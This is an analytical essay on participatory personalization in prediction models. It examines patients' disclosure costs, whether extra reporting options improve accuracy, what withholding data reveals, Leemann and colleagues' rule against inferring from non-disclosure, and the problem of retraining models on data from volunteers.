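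Disclosure costs plausibly rise with the level of detail requested. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) cites a study by Rudnicka and colleagues in which people were willing to share a rough location but resisted sharing a precise one. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes users who gladly share their sleeping hours for health analysis and others who find this too private whatever the benefit. The model can represent such a refusal as a very high cost.

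Participatory personalization works less well for people who act against their own preferences. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) reviews research in which people say data protection is important but often disclose their data anyway. If patients behave this way, reporting an attribute doesn't show that the gain outweighed the drawbacks for them.

Joren and colleagues used the intensive-care data to simulate how patients' reporting costs affect accuracy. They gave each patient a random cost between zero and an upper limit, drew the costs ten times for each limit, and averaged the results. Their supplement gives limits of up to 0.2 (20 percentage points if costs and gains share a scale), but the cost axis in the conference paper's figure runs to 0.5. They report that minimal and sequential systems beat the generic model for each group at every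 level of participation.

This result is almost guaranteed, because the simulated patients report only when the expected gain exceeds a cost that is never negative. The simulation is more useful for showing how quickly the benefit fades as costs rise. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and $\gamma$, and patients can report either everything, for a gain of $g$, or nothing, then a share $g/\gamma$ of the group reports (or everyone, if $g$ exceeds $\gamma$). HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over gain 3.7 points from a full report in the minimal system and 16.7 in the flat one. With a limit of 20 points, about 19% of them would report in the minimal system and 84% in the flat one. Averaged over the whole group, the gains shrink to 0.7 and 13.9 points.

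The supplement describes the same range of costs for everyone, but a positive HIV status is probably much harder to disclose than a negative one. The patients with the most to gain in these data may therefore be the most likely to withhold their status.

#### Do more options mean better accuracy?

According to the conference paper, a system with more reporting options "can only improve performance". The same paper makes this claim about utility too, and there it is right as long as the old options keep their models, since people can ignore an option they don't want. It is wrong about accuracy. Suppose a patient faces these choices, measured in percentage points:

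| Report | Gain in accuracy | Cost of disclosure | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One attribute | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Both attributes | 10 | 6 | 4 |

A minimal system offers only the first and last rows, so the patient reports both attributes and gains 10 points. A flat system adds the middle row, and the patient switches to it, which raises utility from 4 to 6 but lowers accuracy by 2 points. This outcome violates neither the model's assumptions nor the two requirements for a participatory system.

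If the full report has a cost of 12, the effect reverses. The patient would opt out of the minimal system and gain 8 points from the flat one. Extra options can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on costs that Joren and colleagues simulated but did not measure. Their main experiments could not reveal the problem because the simulated patients faced no cost. In the preprint, they justify this by saying that the information is readily available, relevant and legally protected, with an exception for race and ethnicity.

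None of this makes the system a worse form of consent. The patient in the table is better off by their own standards. But a hospital can't assume that giving patients more detailed choices will also make its predictions more accurate.

### When people would rather not have an accurate prediction

The exception that Joren and colleagues make for organ transplants has to cover many other cases, probably including advertising. *RAMP* (2026) describes a model that predicts clicks and purchases when users withhold consent to personalization, and it is hard to see why those users would want the predictions to be accurate.

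*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022; published at AAAI 2024) gives a clearer example, in which a health insurer offers customers a fitness app. Everyone provides base features, such as age and state of residence, and customers who use the app also share health data that can affect their premium. For an unfit customer, a more accurate prediction probably means a higher premium. A display showing this customer "5% better accuracy" would be true but would leave out the likely price increase.

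Leemann and colleagues also analyse customers who see both premiums and share their data only when doing so doesn't raise the price. The insurer must price customers who don't share on their base features alone. Under these conditions, the insurer minimizes its prediction loss by giving sharers its best estimate from the data they share. It can also automate the choice by ignoring optional data whenever they would raise the premium, so the scheme works as a bonus for sharing.

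People who want something other than accuracy can still have a meaningful choice, but only if the display shows the outcome they care about. A participatory system shows and guarantees accuracy, so it would need to be defined differently for this use.

### From the group to the person

The displayed gain is a group average. Suppose a generic and a personalized model disagree about 10 patients in a group of 100, and the personalized model is right about six of them. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. Six patients get a better prediction, four get a worse one, and 90 have disclosed personal data for a prediction that didn't change.

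A patient who knows only this still has a reason to report if an expected gain of 2 points is worth the disclosure. Patients accept similar odds when they agree to a treatment that helps on average. Suriyakumar and colleagues go further and interpret rationality to mean that a majority of the group prefers the personalized model. This doesn't follow, because only six people in the example end up better off.

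Asking the other 90 is a problem for collection limitation. A system could often avoid this by first running its models on the patient's other inputs with every possible answer, then asking the question only if the answer could change the prediction. The algorithm by Joren and colleagues decides what to ask group by group, so it doesn't avoid these unnecessary questions.

Joren and colleagues acknowledge that people may report incorrect information, but their definition doesn't require envy-freeness, so people can sometimes get more accurate predictions by lying. Suppose a system's error rate for a group is 30% when its members opt out, 25% when they report truthfully, and 15% when they pose as another group. The system meets both requirements even though the members get the most accurate predictions by lying.

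As a simple remedy, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving the group the better model. In the learning algorithm, this would mean letting each final group choose among the models for all groups. No group could then do better by lying, at least on the data used for assignment. Even then, they call their conditions "minimal requirements to flag harm rather than a 'rubber stamp' for consent", since people may still find the gain too small.

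### What silence reveals

In the minimal system for the four-group example, only younger women and older men gain by reporting. Not reporting therefore reveals that a person is an older woman or a younger man, and anyone who knows the person's sex can work out their age band. It also reveals the true answer, which is negative for everyone in those two groups.

Leemann and colleagues argue that the decision not to share is itself personal information, which a model should not use without consent. In their insurance example, people who wear smartwatches tend to exercise more, so an insurer could treat a customer's refusal of the app as a sign of poor fitness and charge more. They propose a rule against this, called Availability Inference Restriction. For people who withhold the optional data, the model may use only the base features, and it must satisfy

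$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(g(B), Y) \mid A=0] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f^*(B), Y) \mid A=0]$$

Here $B$ stands for the base features, $Y$ for the true outcome, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $A=0$ for the decision to withhold. The model for non-sharers is $g$, and $f^*$ is the best possible predictor from base features for the whole population. The reasoning is that a model can beat $f^*$ on non-sharers only by using information they did not provide.

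#### Deleting data to protect those who withheld it

Leemann and colleagues train a model to follow the rule by adding altered copies of the training records. In their example, three customers have the same base features and treatment costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000. Only the first two shared a fitness score, so an ordinary model would learn to predict a cost of $64,000 when the score is missing. The method copies the first two records and deletes the score from each copy. Three records now lack a score, and their average cost is $24,000, so the model predicts that amount for anyone with these base features who doesn't share a score.

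When there are several optional features, the method samples a record more often the more optional data it contains, then deletes each optional value with probability one half. Leemann and colleagues prove that a model trained on enough of these data uses only what each person shared. The bound on the remaining squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples but doubles with each added optional feature.

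They tested the method on eight real datasets with random forests. The table shows the share of non-sharers who received the favourable prediction in the five classification tasks.

| Dataset | Withheld feature | Base features only | Ordinary model | With added copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Number of prior offences | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| Diabetes | Glucose | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
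| Adult (income) | Education | 13.9% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| Horse colic | Abdominal appearance | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Water treatment | Oxygen demand | 87.1% | 84.5% | 87.4% |

The ordinary model cut favourable predictions by up to 18.3 points, and the added copies removed nearly all of the difference. But nobody in these data refused to share anything. For COMPAS, diabetes and income, Leemann and colleagues deleted values themselves, with a probability that depended on the value, so the size of the drop partly reflects how strong they made that dependence. The datasets with naturally missing values concern horses and a water treatment plant. The experiments show that a model can make fewer favourable predictions when information is missing, but not how large the drop would be for real people who choose not to share it.

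The protection can also make predictions less accurate for non-sharers. On COMPAS, their error rate was 44.5% with the protected model, compared with 41.5% with the ordinary one. In the insurance illustration, the protection also leaves a shortfall. If the two sharers pay 3,000 and 5,000 dollars and the silent customer pays 24,000, the insurer collects 32,000 dollars to cover costs of 72,000, and someone has to make up the other 40,000.

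#### A cap and a floor

The baseline requirement for participatory systems caps the error of people who opt out at that of the generic model. The rule by Leemann and colleagues sets a floor under the loss of people who withhold data. Each guards against a different abuse. A model that learns from silence can stay under the cap and break the floor, while a needlessly bad model for people who opt out respects the floor and breaks the cap. (Leemann and colleagues prevent this second abuse separately, by asking for the most accurate model that their rule allows.)

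The two approaches are compatible because the best possible generic model meets both requirements exactly. A participatory system with such a model at its root treats people who withhold personal data as it would treat anyone with the same ordinary inputs. At first, the system also can't learn from people's decisions to withhold data, because the original training data contain every attribute for every patient.

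The protection covers only what the model does. A doctor or an insurance clerk who sees that a person left a field blank can still draw conclusions from it, so it is too optimistic to assume that opting out has no downside wherever other people can see the choice.

### Do people understand the gains they see?

Joren and colleagues ran no user study. They accept that the benefits depend on informing people well, and they suggest future research on how to communicate gains and whether people's choices match their own costs and benefits. They say the right information varies with the application and the audience, so they prescribe no particular display and refer designers to research on numeracy and uncertainty.

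The units can mislead patients too. The conference paper describes a fall in error from 21.4% to 10.2% as a reduction of 11.3%. This figure is in percentage points, but a patient could reasonably read it as a relative reduction, from 21.4% to 19.0%. The example displays also show no margin of error, although most of the clinical datasets are too small to establish a gain for every group.

No study seems to have directly tested how people respond to displayed accuracy gains, but some recent studies cover related questions. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), participants used an app that showed them what AI can infer from the data on their phones. Afterwards they were less comfortable granting apps access to data, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions. Thirteen participants, however, said they would be more comfortable sharing.

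A participatory system displays only the gain from sharing personal data, not the risk. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* cites research in which reminders of privacy risks made people focus less on the benefits, so showing only the benefits may tilt the choice towards sharing. One remedy would be to show an estimate of the privacy risk next to the gain. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) offers design recommendations for this kind of display.

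Visible benefits may also encourage people to share more over time. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that learns about people from what they do on their computers. Two of its five testers wanted to keep using it and looked for ways to give it more data, despite initial privacy concerns. This is a very small sample. The testers could also watch the system improve, while a patient who gets a single prediction can rely only on the displayed number.

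Intensive care is an awkward setting for this kind of choice. Many patients are too ill to read a display, so a relative or doctor would have to decide for them. The hospital may also already have their age and HIV status on file, in which case the choice would only be about whether the model may use the data.

### Retraining on volunteers' data

Models need new data as patients and treatments change, but a participatory system collects personal attributes only from people who choose to report them. Joren and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to retrain a model or update its displayed gains on these data alone. In the four-group example, only younger women and older men would report, and all of them are positive. A model trained only on their data would predict positive for everyone, including the 51 people who did not report, all of whom are negative.

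They suggest reweighting as one remedy, though they call it an open problem. If a group made up 20% of the original data but only 5% of the new reports, each of its reports would count four times. This works only if the members who report resemble those who don't. If the sickest patients hold back, extra weight on the healthier ones won't correct the error, and in the four-group example there are no older women to reweight. Reweighting also assumes that the mix of patients hasn't changed since the original data, because a group that has become rarer looks the same as a group that has stopped reporting.

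They also suggest asking for data separately. They appeal to purpose specification, the principle that an organisation should state why it collects data. The hospital can ask patients to volunteer data to improve the model, but patients should be free to opt out of giving data to personalize a prediction. A separate request could reach people who gain nothing from personalization and whom the system would otherwise never ask. Without such a request, the hospital can't find out that a previously pruned option has become useful. Because only volunteers would contribute, the hospital would still need to check how they differ from those who decline.

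The generic model largely avoids this problem because it doesn't use the optional attributes. The hospital can keep it current with data from every patient whose ordinary inputs and outcome it records, even as the personalized models become outdated. The displayed gain is the difference in performance between the two, so it will become outdated too unless enough people in each group keep reporting their attributes.
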